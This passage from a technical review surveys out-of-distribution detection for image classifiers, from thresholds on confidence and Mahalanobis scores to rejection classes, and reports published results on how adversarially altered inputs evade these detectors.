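The first line takes a single attack step towards higher confidence, which helps because genuine inputs tend to gain more confidence from it than outliers do. Typical settings are T = 1000 and η = 0.0014. At that temperature, all ten probabilities of a CIFAR-10 classifier are close to 0.1, and the largest depends almost entirely on how far the top logit is above the average logit. A lead of 10 gives about 0.1010 and a lead of 5 about 0.1005, so the threshold has to separate numbers that differ in the fourth decimal place.

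The *Mahalanobis distance* uses the network's features, the values z in the layer just before the logits. The developer averages the features of each class's training images to get a centre μ_k, and computes one covariance matrix Σ, which records how the features normally vary around those centres. The score is

S(x) = −min_k (z − μ_k)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ_k)

The Σ⁻¹ scales distance relative to normal variation. Suppose one feature has a standard deviation of 2 and another, unrelated to it, has 0.5. A difference of 1 in the first feature adds 0.25 to the distance, while the same difference in the second adds 4. A variant, the *relative* Mahalanobis distance, subtracts the distance to a single cloud fitted to all the training images regardless of class.

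### Choosing the threshold

To set the threshold, the developer scores genuine inputs held out from training. With 1,000 of them, a threshold between the 50th and 51st lowest scores accepts 95%. This method is appealing largely because it requires no outliers. The classifier will reject about 5% of later genuine inputs, provided that they resemble the held-out ones, but the developer can't tell from this how many outliers it will accept.

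Choosing the score is harder, because the best choice depends on how the classifier was trained. In *One Model, Many Behaviors*, Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026) tested 21 post-hoc detectors on eight collections of untampered outliers, using 56 networks that shared a design and ImageNet training data but differed in training method. No detector was best everywhere. Outlier detection tended to improve with network accuracy up to the standard network's 76.19%, then got slightly worse as accuracy rose further. Krumpl and colleagues found that some modern training methods, such as blending pairs of training images, narrow the range of the top logits, so the logits of genuine inputs and outliers overlap more. A developer who retrains a classifier to gain accuracy may therefore need to choose the score again.

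### The early warning

In 2019, Sehwag and colleagues tested how well two detectors catch outliers that an attacker has altered. The detectors were ODIN and a *confidence-calibrated* classifier, which is trained to give every class equal probability on synthetic outliers. Both used CIFAR-10 as the genuine data and a threshold that accepted 95% of it. They caught close to 85% of unmodified outliers. The team then ran 100 steps of PGD on each outlier, targeting a randomly chosen class. The table gives the percentage of altered outliers that each detector missed.

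| Source of the outliers | ODIN, 8/255 | Calibrated, 8/255 | ODIN, 16/255 | Calibrated, 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | 72.6 | 4.6 | 99.8 | 5.2 |
| Internet photographs | 81.6 | 42.5 | 98.7 | 45.4 |
| VOC12 photographs | 74.4 | 47.1 | 97.4 | 47.2 |
| ImageNet | 68.8 | 46.4 | 97.4 | 47.5 |
| Random noise | 0 | 20.9 | 4.2 | 21.9 |

The attacker did not need to know about either detector. Both reject inputs with low confidence, and an attacker who wants a particular label raises the confidence in that label anyway. Altering the outliers raised mean confidence from 0.53 to 1.00. The attacker could also target any of the ten classes, since mean confidence reached at least 0.99 for each.

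The low miss rates in the table are less reassuring than they look. ODIN stopped nearly all the altered noise on one network but missed close to 100% on another. The calibrated classifier missed at most 47.5% at these two budgets, and its miss rate stayed well below 100% even when Sehwag and colleagues removed the limit on the size of the change. With no limit, an attacker could turn the outlier into a photograph of a cat, so a working attack should have succeeded every time. The team suspects that the network's gradients did little to guide the attack, in which case the classifier's lower miss rates partly reflect a weak attack.

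They also tried two detectors designed for altered inputs, this time with attacks that took the detector into account. *Feature squeezing* compares the classifier's output before and after simplifying the image, for example by reducing the number of colour levels. On CIFAR-10, every altered outlier got past it and received the attacker's chosen label. *MagNet* uses a second network trained to reproduce genuine images, and rejects inputs that it reproduces badly. Up to 97.3% of altered outliers got past MagNet on CIFAR-10, but at most 1.2% of altered photographs did on MNIST. Photographs look so unlike handwritten digits that their reproduction error was around ten times the threshold, and the attack could not reduce it enough. Detection seems easier when the genuine inputs are simple and alike.

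### Networks trained to resist attacks

Adversarial training makes labels harder to change, but Sehwag and colleagues found that much of this protection does not extend to outliers. On an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, an attacker with a budget of 8/255 got the network to assign a randomly chosen label to 22.9% of genuine photographs, 44.9% of ImageNet pictures, 54.9% of VOC12 photographs and 87.9% of random noise images. The gap was wider on MNIST, where the rate was 1.5% for genuine digits and between 95% and 100% for photographs and noise.

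A defence with a mathematical guarantee had the same gap. Training with the *convex polytope relaxation* gives a provable limit on how often an attack can succeed near genuine images. When a classifier trained this way on MNIST was attacked with a budget of 0.1 of the brightness range, the attacks succeeded on 0.6% of genuine digits but on 72.1% of ImageNet pictures. Both kinds of training protect the area around genuine images, and altered outliers start outside that area.

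On the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, these attacks succeeded at most 12.2% of the time for any kind of outlier when the target was the class with the lowest predicted probability. Successful outliers aimed at random classes had a mean confidence of 0.86 or less, compared with 0.93 for genuine photographs, so a threshold could reject some of them.

Changing the training data helped more. Sehwag and colleagues added 5,000 ImageNet pictures to the adversarial training as an extra class, and the success rate of attacks using altered ImageNet pictures fell from 44.9% to 7.4%. Accuracy on genuine photographs fell by at most one percentage point when they added a single collection. The benefit carried over only partly to other outliers. For VOC12 photographs, the attack success rate fell from 54.9% to 36.3%. The benefit also shrank when the attacker's budget doubled.

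### A moderation service and printed signs

Sehwag and colleagues also attacked a commercial system whose internals they could not see. Clarifai's content moderation service sorted images into "safe", "suggestive", "explicit", "gore" and "drugs", and returned a confidence for each. The researchers started with 30 images of handwritten digits, clothing and random noise, all of which the service had labelled safe. They estimated the gradient by submitting slightly different versions of each image and comparing the confidences. They needed 3,000 queries on average to get every image classified under each of the other four labels, with a mean confidence of 0.7. Someone could use such images to swamp human moderators with false alarms.

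For traffic signs, the changes had to work after printing and photography, so the team included random variations in lighting, angle and size in the optimisation. They altered logos slightly and made custom signs with no limit on the changes within the sign's area. A classifier with 98.5% accuracy on its test data gave the custom signs the attacker's chosen label 95.2% of the time.

### Large pretrained models

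The networks in those tests were small by later standards, and a larger model's scores might be harder to manipulate. Fort (2022), in *Adversarial vulnerability of powerful near out-of-distribution detection*, tested this with a large vision transformer, pretrained on a much bigger collection of images and then tuned on CIFAR-100. The outliers were CIFAR-10 photographs, which look very similar but show other classes. The best detector had an AUROC of 98%, slightly above the human benchmark of about 96%. Fort then altered 128 of the outliers by at most 1/255, an eighth of the usual CIFAR budget, following the gradient of whichever score the detector used.

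| Score | AUROC, unaltered outliers | AUROC, altered outliers |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 94.28% | 27.48% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 97.98% | 41.33% |
| Relative Mahalanobis distance | 97.11% | 71.84% |
| Image-text similarity (CLIP) | 94.68% | Below 10% |

An AUROC below 50% means that the detector usually scores altered outliers as more genuine than genuine photographs. The last row uses CLIP, a model trained on captioned images that measures how well any picture matches any text. The score was the picture's highest match with any known class name minus its highest match with any outlier class name. This detector needed no training on either set of photographs, but it was the easiest to fool.

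Averaging the scores of two networks helped somewhat. Under attack, the Mahalanobis distance reached 68.67% with the pair, compared with about 55% for each network alone, and the relative version reached 78.64% with the pair. Image size mattered more. The transformer takes images of 384 × 384 pixels, so Fort had enlarged the 32 × 32 CIFAR photographs before altering them. When the attacker could alter only the small originals, which have 1/144 as many pixels, the Mahalanobis distance still reached 93.11%. The advantage of the relative distance depended on the outliers, and its score fell to 43.22% against altered photographs of house numbers.

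### Image-text models since 2025

CLIP-style models have become a popular basis for detectors because a developer can describe the known classes in words. Their results vary widely, even on untampered images. *Maximum concept matching* scores an image by its similarity to the known class names, and *NegLabel* also compares it with about 10,000 other names. With ImageNet as the genuine data, *Cross-modal Proxy Evolving for OOD Detection with Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports an FPR95 of 68.54% for concept matching and 23.73% for NegLabel on outliers that look quite unlike ImageNet. On similar-looking outliers, the figures were 79.02% and 69.45%. *An Empirical Analysis of VLM-based OOD Detection* (Lee, Cao and colleagues, 2025) found that such detectors tolerate common image noise but are very sensitive to prompt wording.

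A genuine image that has been altered can keep both a confident label and plausible similarities to the texts, as Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026) note in *Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models*. They compare each image with a wide range of general prompts, unrelated to the class names, and train a small network to recognise unusual patterns in the results. The network also performed well on attacks that were not in its training data. *A Classifier-Agnostic Zero-Shot Adversarial Attack Detection via CLIP* (2026) presents a method that needs no training and separates altered images from clean ones for most types of attack. The hardest altered images to detect came from DeepFool and Carlini–Wagner, two attacks that search for very small changes.

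Attackers adapt to defences of this kind too. *You Don't Protect if You Don't Expect* (ICML 2026) describes an adaptive attack that markedly weakened a range of defences added to CLIP after training, across 13 datasets.

### Sixteen detectors on altered genuine inputs

In *Deciphering the Definition of Adversarial Robustness for Post-Hoc OOD Detectors*, Lorenz, Fernandez and colleagues (2024) tested whether 16 post-hoc detectors notice when genuine inputs have been altered. This was a mild test because they attacked only the classifier, not the detector, but they still judged the performance of all 16 inadequate. The table shows the AUROC, in per cent, for some of these detectors on an ImageNet network.

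| Score | PGD | Single gradient step | DeepFool | Altered patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 4.08 | 70.45 | 60.76 | 22.21 |
| Energy | 0.12 | 74.42 | 63.79 | 10.64 |
| ODIN | 0.91 | 72.56 | 65.46 | 15.89 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 99.95 | 52.93 | 49.18 | 89.98 |
| Relative Mahalanobis distance | 95.23 | 73.33 | 65.11 | 50.99 |

The pattern follows from how the attacks work. PGD keeps altering the image after the label has changed, so the classifier becomes very confident in the wrong class, and scores based on its output rank the altered image above almost every genuine one. The extra alteration probably also moves the image's features far from any class centre, which the Mahalanobis distance detects. DeepFool looks for the smallest change that flips the label and stops just across the boundary, so the Mahalanobis distance has little to detect.

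The 99.95% therefore applies to attackers who ignore the detector. Fort did target the Mahalanobis distance, and a change of 1/255 lowered its score from 97.98% to 41.33%, although Fort altered outliers and used a different network.

Combining scores makes it less likely that an attack will go undetected by all of them. Gursoy and Mansard found that several good detectors performed close to chance on at least one of four ImageNet networks under attack, and that different detectors failed on different networks. Their TriScore combines an energy score, an estimate of how easily the label would flip, and a measure of how much the output changes when the image is mirrored or cropped. On all four networks, it had a higher average AUROC under attack than each of 15 existing detectors, but these attacks also weren't designed to evade the detector.

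### Smoothing the score with noise

A more direct defence is to make the score itself harder to move. An optimised change is finely tuned to the network, so random noise may disrupt it. Stoica, Hekal and Lomuscio (2026), in *A Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Framework via Synergistic Smoothing*, build a detector called ROSS on this idea. It can use any of the usual scores as its base and works as follows:

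1. Make 25 copies of the input and add different random noise to each, with a standard deviation of 0.1.
2. Compute the base score of every copy.
3. Take the median, S_med. A few extreme copies hardly affect it.
4. Measure instability as the *median absolute deviation*, σ_med, which is the median distance of the 25 scores from S_med.
5. Compare S_med with S₉₅, the value that 95% of held-out genuine inputs exceed. If S_med is lower, it becomes the final score. If it is higher, the final score is S₉₅ + (S_med − S₉₅) · (1 + λ/σ_med), with λ = 0.05.

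Suppose five copies score 0.60, 0.90, 0.92, 0.93 and 0.95. The median is 0.92, and the distances from it are 0.32, 0.02, 0, 0.01 and 0.03. The median of those distances, 0.02, is the instability. If S₉₅ is 0.80, the excess of 0.12 is multiplied by 3.5 and added back to 0.80, giving a final score of 1.22. An input with the same median but an instability of 0.10 would score only 0.98. Stoica and colleagues expect outliers to be less stable, because training has not shaped the network's behaviour around them.

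The bonus never moves an input across S₉₅. A developer who puts the rejection threshold exactly there accepts the same inputs with or without it, and only a stricter threshold makes use of the instability score. On CIFAR-100, the full score and the median alone had almost identical FPR95 for unaltered outliers, 69.48% and 69.45%. On CIFAR-10 the full score did better, with 45.77% against 53.79%. (Both comparisons used GEN, a score based on entropy, as the base.)

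The main test used 40 steps of PGD to raise the scores of CIFAR-10 outliers. The results are averages over six sets of outliers, with maximum softmax probability as the base score.

| Perturbation budget | FPR95, plain | AUROC, plain | FPR95, ROSS | AUROC, ROSS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 92.59% | 57.81% | 55.87% | 77.65% |
| 4/255 | 99.27% | 25.06% | 69.03% | 69.98% |
| 8/255 | 99.99% | 3.76% | 89.83% | 52.65% |

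ROSS improves greatly on a score that the attacker controls almost completely, but at 8/255 it still accepts about nine in ten altered outliers, and its AUROC is close to that of random guessing. The best base score, which estimates the distance to the nearest class boundary, lowered the FPR95 only to 81.99%.

More noise doesn't solve the problem, because it also makes ordinary outliers harder to tell from genuine inputs. With GEN as the base, noise of 0.025 gave an AUROC of 91.15% on unaltered outliers and 18.94% on outliers altered by up to 8/255. Noise of 0.1 gave 84.72% and 54.32%. At 0.25 they were 58.84% and 50.46%, so the attack made little difference only because the detector was already poor on unaltered outliers.

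All these attacks followed the gradient of the plain base score, not of ROSS. In an appendix, Stoica and colleagues describe an adaptive attack on ROSS itself, which averages the gradient over random noise. It left the AUROC about 3 percentage points higher than the ordinary attack did. They argue that with noise this weak, the plain gradient guides an attack better than a noisy average. They report a result for only one setting, with five noisy copies and a budget of 4/255, so a better adaptive attack may exist and would lower the figures in the table. They present ROSS as a first line of defence and suggest that stronger attacks may need detectors with adversarial training.

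### Where a threshold is useful

A threshold still protects reasonably well against inputs that nobody has optimised to fool the classifier. ODIN caught more than 78% of the unmodified outliers in every collection that Sehwag and colleagues tried. Someone who submits an unrelated picture without optimising it can't control which label it gets, and the classifier will usually give that label low confidence.

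A confidence threshold can also catch some attacks that stop as soon as the label changes. On CIFAR-10, Lorenz and colleagues measured an AUROC of 86.85% for plain confidence against DeepFool. About 40% of the altered images passed a threshold that accepted 95% of genuine ones. An attacker can avoid detection by continuing to optimise after the label changes, as PGD does by default.

Using a threshold adds little computation. Plain confidence needs none beyond the classification itself, and ROSS raised the time per image only from 9.6 to 11.43 milliseconds on an ordinary graphics card, because the card processes the 25 copies together. An attack can also take modest resources. The Clarifai attack needed only the confidences that the service returned and a few thousand queries per image, without access to the network itself.

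## Training an extra class for inputs to reject

A standard classifier is trained only on inputs it should accept, and a rejection threshold relies on that classifier's scores. The alternative is to also train the classifier on examples it should reject and give them their own class, called a rejection, background, outlier, garbage, dustbin or NULL class. This works well on inputs that resemble those examples, but a new kind of spoofed input can still get an ordinary label.

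### From K classes to K+1

The developer adds one logit, f_(K+1), to the network's last layer and extends the softmax over all K+1 logits, so the network can assign probability to "none of these". Genuine training inputs keep their labels, and every example to reject gets the label K+1. The loss is the usual cross-entropy, −log p_y, where p_y is the network's probability for the input's label y. If a CIFAR-10 network gives the eleventh class a probability of 0.2 for a picture of a mushroom, the loss is 1.61, and if it gives a probability of 0.9, the loss is 0.11.

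After training, the developer can reject an input when the extra class has the highest probability, which requires no threshold. However, this rule can reject inputs that are more likely to be genuine than not. For example, if the probabilities are 0.40 for the extra class, 0.35 for cat and 0.25 for dog, the rule rejects the input even though the ordinary classes total 0.60. The developer can instead reject an input when p_(K+1) exceeds a chosen threshold.

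*Towards Dependable Deep Convolutional Neural Networks (CNNs) with Out-distribution Learning* (2018) reports that a very large extra class increases errors on ordinary inputs, while a small one does not make the network more resistant to attack.

### What the extra class estimates

With unlimited data and a flexible enough network, training would lead to a specific output, which Bitterwolf, Meinke and colleagues (2022), in *Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection*, use to compare several methods. Let a be the share of genuine inputs in training and b = 1 − a the share of inputs to reject. Let p_in(x) and p_out(x) be the densities of the two groups, meaning how common inputs like x are in each. If the network gives the extra class a probability of q at x, the ordinary classes share 1 − q. The part of the expected loss at x that depends on q is

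a · p_in(x) · (−log(1 − q)) + b · p_out(x) · (−log q)

Setting the derivative with respect to q to zero gives a · p_in(x)/(1 − q) = b · p_out(x)/q, and solving for q gives

p(reject | x) = b · p_out(x) / (a · p_in(x) + b · p_out(x))

Suppose inputs like x are ten times as common among the examples to reject as among genuine inputs. If the two groups are equally large, the ideal output is 0.91. If only 1% of training inputs are examples to reject, the ideal output is 0.09. A network trained on a half-and-half mixture will therefore reject too readily if inputs to reject are rare in use, unless the developer corrects for the difference.

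Only the ratio of the two densities matters, however small both are. With equal groups, densities of 10⁻³⁰ for genuine inputs and 10⁻³³ for examples to reject give a rejection probability of about 0.001, and swapping them gives 0.999. No realistic training set contains an example from such a region, so the developer can't learn which density is larger. Both terms of the loss are also practically zero there, so the choice of q barely affects the loss. The network's output there depends on how it happens to extrapolate from examples elsewhere, and it may well assign a new kind of spoofed input to an ordinary class with high confidence.

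The formula is undefined where both densities are zero. Bitterwolf and colleagues therefore recommend drawing training outliers from a distribution that covers the whole input space. Uniform random noise does so in theory, but they prove that an ideal classifier separating genuine inputs from uniform noise ranks inputs in the same order as the density p_in(x), which is a weak score for detecting outliers. A network that learns to distinguish photographs from noise learns little about photographs of unfamiliar objects. The formula also takes p_out from examples the developer collected, but an attacker can choose inputs afterwards.

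### Retraining on fooling images

The most direct choice of examples is the spoofed inputs that fooled the previous classifier. Nguyen and colleagues trained a network on MNIST, evolved CPPN images that it confidently labelled as digits, put those images in an eleventh class and trained a new network on the enlarged set. They repeated the process with each new network until they had trained 15.

The first batch contained 6,000 images from 300 runs of evolution, to match the size of a digit class, and each later round added 1,000. Half of each run's images came from its first generation and half from its last. By the fifteenth network, fooling images made up 19,000 of the 79,000 training images, or about a quarter.

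This did not protect the network, as evolution still produced many unrecognisable images that the second network labelled as digits with 99.99% confidence. The median confidence for newly evolved images dropped to 72.52% for the fourth network and 76.13% for the seventh, but it was at least 98.62% for every network from the eighth onwards. The networks had still learned the extra class. Going by the published error rates, the fifteenth misclassified only about two of 2,300 held-out fooling images from earlier rounds, although its median confidence for new ones was 99.15%.

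Retraining worked better on ImageNet than on MNIST. Nguyen and colleagues added 9,000 fooling images as a 1,001st class, about seven times as many as in an ordinary class, and retrained the network once. Its median confidence in newly evolved fooling images fell from 88.1% to 11.7%, and its error rate on ordinary photographs stayed at 42.6%. Retraining did not prevent fooling when the extra class was not over-represented. On MNIST, over-representing the extra class made no difference.

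Nguyen and colleagues suspect that CPPN images are easier to tell from photographs than from handwritten digits. To test what the retrained ImageNet network had learned, they gave it 70 recognisable CPPN pictures that people had bred on the website Picbreeder. It put 45 of them in the extra class, although it had not been trained on any like them. It had learned to recognise the general style of CPPN images, which helps explain why it was hard to evolve new ones that fooled it. But an attacker can also make fooling images pixel by pixel or by gradient ascent, and those have a different style. Rejecting a picture that people can recognise may also be a mistake, depending on what the classifier is for.

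### Training on altered genuine inputs

Grosse, Manoharan and colleagues (2017), in *On the (Statistical) Detection of Adversarial Examples*, filled the extra class with altered genuine inputs. They trained an ordinary network, attacked it on its own training data, and trained a second network on batches that were two-thirds genuine and one-third altered. They labelled every altered input an outlier, however small the change.

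They used two attacks. One takes a single gradient step that changes every pixel. The other, JSMA, repeatedly changes whichever pixel does most to raise the probability of a chosen class, so it alters only a few pixels. The table shows the results on MNIST, with the attacker computing the changes directly on the network with the extra class. The step sizes are fractions of the brightness range.

| Attack used in training | Attack used in testing | Rejected | Accepted with a wrong label |
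|---|---|---|---|
| Single step, 0.275 | Single step, 0.28 | 99.91% | 0.08% |
| JSMA | JSMA | 83.76% | 16.22% |
| JSMA | Single step, 0.1 | 77.16% | 20.8% |
| JSMA | Single step, 0.4 | 98.45% | 1.33% |
| Single step, 0.275 | JSMA | 9.63% | 90.37% |

An extra class trained on JSMA images also caught most single-step alterations, but one trained on single-step alterations missed nine out of ten JSMA images. The near-perfect figure in the first row is partly due to the single-step attack's goal, which is only to move the image away from its correct label. Moving it into the extra class meets that goal as well as moving it into any other class. The JSMA attack targeted the most probable ordinary class, as an attacker who knows about the defence would.

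Accuracy on unaltered digits fell slightly, from 99.2% to between 98.0% and 98.8%, and the network rejected about 0.5% of them. On DREBIN, a collection of Android apps described by yes-or-no features, the extra class didn't stop JSMA from succeeding, but the attack had to change up to 5.8 features instead of 2.3.

Grosse and colleagues also tested an attacker who couldn't see the network's weights and attacked a substitute trained on the same data. On DREBIN, the defended network mislabelled only 0.8% of the inputs altered to fool a substitute without an outlier class. When the attacker knew about the defence and gave the substitute an outlier class too, the figure rose to 35.8%.

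A fixed outlier label has another drawback. Genuine inputs also vary a little, and a network trained to reject every small change may reject some of them. Hosseini, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Blocking Transferability of Adversarial Examples in Black-Box Learning Systems*, therefore made the label depend on the size of the change. Their method, NULL labelling, has three steps:

1. Train the network briefly on genuine inputs.
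2. Attack it on held-out inputs by changing one pixel at a time until the label flips, and record how many changes each input needs. If 60% of the inputs flip after changes to at most 5% of their pixels, then altered inputs with 5% of pixels changed get a NULL probability of 0.6.
3. Continue training on genuine and altered inputs in equal proportion, using a random number of changed pixels and the matching NULL probability.

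Most of the remaining probability goes to the correct class, which gets q · (1 − p_NULL), where q is 0.9 for MNIST. The other ordinary classes split the rest equally. With p_NULL = 0.6, the target is 0.6 for NULL, 0.36 for the correct digit and about 0.004 for each of the other nine. The loss is the cross-entropy against these target probabilities instead of a single label.

Hosseini and colleagues tested the method only against attackers who could not see the network's weights, so their results don't show what would happen if an attacker could follow the defended network's own gradient. The attackers they tested trained a substitute network on 100 labelled digits, or 150 traffic signs, and transferred altered inputs from it. Some could also query the defended network for labels, but this helped little because it mostly returned NULL. When the perturbation was 10% of the maximum, 66% of targeted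 attacks transferred to an undefended MNIST network, and none transferred to one trained with NULL labelling. On 43 classes of German traffic signs, the success rate against the defended network was near zero for attacks that changed a few pixels and below 10% for those that changed all of them. Medium-sized changes were the most dangerous, because small ones usually left the correct label in place and large ones usually led to NULL. Accuracy on unaltered inputs was 99.46% for digits and 97.37% for signs, close to that of an ordinary network.

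### Training on natural outliers

Producing altered inputs for training takes a lot of computation, and the JSMA results show that a network can fail badly on an attack it wasn't trained on. In *Out-distribution Training Confers Robustness to Deep Neural Networks*, Abbasi and Gagné (2018) used no attacks in training. For MNIST, they filled the extra class with 10,000 pictures of printed letters. For CIFAR-10, they used 30,000 CIFAR-100 photographs, leaving out groups such as vehicles that overlap with the ten known classes. The networks rejected 99.96% of held-out letters and 95.36% of held-out CIFAR-100 photographs.

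They then tested genuine inputs altered by a single gradient step computed on a different network. The untargeted step moved the input away from its correct label, and the targeted step moved it towards the class to which that network gave the lowest probability.

| Data and attack | Wrong labels, ordinary network | Wrong labels, with extra class | Rejected, with extra class | Correct labels, with extra class |
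|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, untargeted | 65.86% | 15.66% | 65.19% | 19.15% |
| MNIST, targeted | 80.01% | 2.91% | 95.92% | 1.17% |
| CIFAR-10, untargeted | 47.60% | 24.52% | 30.46% | 45.02% |
| CIFAR-10, targeted | 35.42% | 11.82% | 39.06% | 49.12% |

The extra class removed between about half and nearly all of the accepted errors. It also led to the rejection of some inputs that the ordinary network would have labelled correctly. On CIFAR-10, the ordinary network labelled 64.58% of the targeted inputs correctly, while the network with the extra class labelled only 49.12% correctly. Accuracy on unaltered photographs also fell, from 90.53% to 88.58%.

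The protection was weaker when the attacker had full access to the defended network. With two gradient steps, each 0.03 of the brightness range, targeted attacks on CIFAR-10 succeeded 58.93% of the time against the defended network and 86.86% against the ordinary one. On MNIST, with steps of 0.2, the rates were 35.76% and 94.48%. Abbasi and Gagné acknowledge that more steps can raise these rates, and the attacks used on threshold detectors took 100 steps.

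In *Controlling Over-generalization and its Effect on Adversarial Examples Generation and Detection*, Abbasi, Rajabi and colleagues (2018) propose choosing a collection of natural outliers by giving each candidate collection to an ordinary network and counting how many outliers it confidently assigns to each class. An even spread suggests that the collection surrounds all the classes. A CIFAR-10 network put most pictures of house numbers into five of its ten classes but spread CIFAR-100 photographs more evenly, so they consider CIFAR-100 the better training set. The test takes little compute, but a collection can pass it and still leave large parts of the input space empty.

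They also add blends of genuine images to cover the areas between classes. Each blend is the pixel-by-pixel average of an image and its nearest neighbour from another class, as measured in the network's features. Training the extra class only on altered inputs did too little to stop the network from labelling ordinary outliers, because altered inputs cluster around the boundaries between known classes.

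### Placing outliers around the data

If outliers cannot fill the whole input space, a developer might place them close around the genuine data and hope that the network also rejects everything farther out. Vernekar, Gaurav and colleagues (2019) argue in *Analysis of Confident-Classifiers for Out-of-Distribution Detection* that this is more likely to work with a rejection class than with training the network to give outliers equal probability in every ordinary class.

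Their argument builds on Hein and colleagues' result that, far from the data, the class whose logit has the steepest slope takes nearly all the probability. To keep confidence low there, at least two ordinary classes would have to tie exactly for the steepest slope in every region that stretches to infinity. Training on outliers near the data does not enforce such ties. Suppose two logits are 1.01t and 1.00t, where t measures the distance from the data. At t = 1, the top class has a probability of 0.5025, which looks suitably uncertain, but at t = 1,000 it has 0.99995. A rejection class avoids the problem if its slope is the steepest, because the classifier then becomes more confident with distance that the input should be rejected.

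Vernekar and colleagues tested this on points in a plane. The genuine data formed two round clusters centred 20 units apart, with the training outliers close around them, and the test points came from a square 100 units wide. The network trained to give outliers equal class probabilities was highly confident about many points far from the clusters, while the network with a rejection class rejected the outliers. When the training outliers covered the whole square, both networks worked and neither was clearly better.

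They can't guarantee that training gives the rejection class the steepest slope. The 2023 work on far-away data proves that its extra class dominates far from the training data. Neither argument strictly applies to images, and nor does Hein's theorem. Lee and colleagues, who introduced the approach that Vernekar's team criticises, had also tried a rejection class and found it worse. Vernekar's team suspects that the cause was the outliers, which Lee's team had produced with a generative adversarial network. When Vernekar's team trained such a network from scratch on two-dimensional data, its outliers covered only part of the boundary.

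*Out-of-distribution Detection in Classifiers via Generation* (2019) proposed a better generator of outliers. It uses a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses each image into a few numbers and reconstructs the image from them. For MNIST, eight numbers describe an image of 784 pixels. Varying those numbers gives the directions in which digits normally change, leaving 776 directions in which they rarely change. The method produces one kind of outlier by moving a genuine image a short way in a random combination of those 776 directions, which mostly alters the background. It produces another kind, usually with a distorted object, by choosing compressed values at the edge of the range that contains 95% of a class's training images and reconstructing an image from them.

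With digits as the genuine data and handwritten letters as outliers, the resulting rejection class had an FPR95 of 1.6%, compared with 25.7% for ODIN and 31.0% for Lee's approach. The rejection class gave no advantage when the outliers were very similar to the genuine data. With the digits 0 to 4 as known classes and 5 to 9 as outliers, its FPR95 was 23.0%, compared with 20.4% for ODIN. The experiments used only small greyscale images and included no outliers altered to fool the network.

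### Rejection class or low confidence

Bitterwolf and colleagues showed that the two kinds of training estimate almost the same things. Write g(x) for the probability that x is genuine, which is one minus the ideal rejection probability derived above, and m(x) for the probability of the most likely class if x is genuine. A network with a rejection class offers two natural scores:

s₁(x) = g(x)

s₂(x) = g(x) · m(x)

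The first is one minus the probability of the extra class, and the second is the highest probability among the ordinary classes. A network trained towards equal probabilities on outliers, if it reached the ideal solution, would have a confidence of

s₃(x) = g(x) · (m(x) − 1/K) + 1/K

All three scores depend on g(x), but s₂ and s₃ also depend on how clearly the input belongs to one class. Suppose there are ten classes, and one input has g = 0.9 and m = 0.5, while another has g = 0.5 and m = 0.95. The first input looks more acceptable by s₁ (0.9 against 0.5), but the second looks more acceptable by s₂ (0.475 against 0.45) and s₃ (0.525 against 0.46).

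To compare the methods fairly, Bitterwolf and colleagues trained them with the same network design, schedule and outliers. The outliers came from OpenImages, a large collection of photographs. The table shows the FPR95 with CIFAR-10 as the genuine data.

| Test outliers | Ordinary network | Low-confidence training | Rejection class, s₁ | Rejection class, s₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of seven new collections | 53.01% | 15.20% | 18.83% | 16.52% |
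| House numbers | 47.87% | 9.58% | 2.36% | 7.51% |
| CIFAR-100 | 60.43% | 54.05% | 72.00% | 55.16% |
| Held-out OpenImages | 63.71% | 3.46% | 0.05% | 1.65% |

Averaged over five combinations of genuine data and training outliers, the FPR95 was 19.53% for low-confidence training and 19.29% and 19.58% for the two rejection-class scores. Bitterwolf and colleagues conclude that no method is clearly best and recommend s₂ as the safest choice for unfamiliar situations.

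The results for individual collections show the gap in the training data. With s₁, the network with a rejection class accepted almost no OpenImages pictures, but it accepted more CIFAR-100 outliers than a network trained without any outliers. CIFAR-100 photographs closely resemble CIFAR-10 ones, so the network had probably learned partly to recognise the look of OpenImages, much as Nguyen's network had learned the style of CPPN images. Using s₂ reduces this problem because it also rejects inputs that don't clearly belong to any class. But an attacker who optimises an input towards one ordinary class raises the probability that s₂ measures.

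These results are consistent with those of Vernekar and colleagues. The equivalence holds for ideal outputs on inputs where the training distributions determine those outputs. Vernekar's team also found that neither kind of network was clearly better when outliers covered the whole test area. Their argument for a rejection class is about regions without training examples, where the two kinds of network can extrapolate differently.

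### Tests since 2025

*Beyond Toy Benchmarks* (Shah, 2026) tested a rejection class on a more practical task, classifying photographs of apple leaves as healthy or as showing one of four diseases. The rejection class was trained on only 1,600 pictures from ImageNet-O, a collection of images chosen because ImageNet classifiers confidently mislabel them. The table gives the FPR95 on other outliers.

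| Method | Cars | Textures | Flowers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network, confidence | 100% | 94.2% | 100% |
| Low-confidence training | 55.1% | 27.6% | 84.7% |
| Training on the energy score | 30.6% | 23.1% | 21.2% |
| Rejection class | 0% | 0% | 0.1% |

The network with the rejection class was also slightly more accurate on leaves than the ordinary network, averaging 94.4% across classes against 93.4%. Shah treats this network's result as an approximate upper bound because it relies on labelled outliers, although the two methods above it in the table used the same 1,600 pictures.

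Shah's methods differed in more than their treatment of outliers, which may explain the large gap between them despite Bitterwolf's finding that the methods perform similarly. The network with a rejection class started from general ImageNet weights and had a separate yes-or-no output for each class instead of a shared softmax. The low-confidence network started from the finished leaf classifier and used a much lower learning rate. Apple leaves are also a narrow subject, so a network may be able to reject almost anything else by its general appearance. None of the outliers had been altered to make the network classify them as leaves.

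A developer can also choose outliers that resemble the wrong inputs users are expected to submit. *Gradient Attention Map Based Verification of Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2025) describes a classifier that sorts one type of medical X-ray into five stages and has a sixth "garbage" class, trained on similar-looking X-rays of other structures, such as the chin. This suits a clinic where someone might submit the wrong X-ray by accident.

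*RODEO* (2025) describes training meant to resist attacks. It generates outliers for the extra class and trains the network on adversarially altered versions of both the outliers and the genuine inputs. The rejection score is the extra class's logit. The tests attack this score by altering outliers so that the network accepts them and genuine inputs so that it rejects them. The attacks include PGD with 1,000 steps and AutoAttack, a standard combination of strong attacks, with budgets of 8/255 for small images and 2/255 for large ones.

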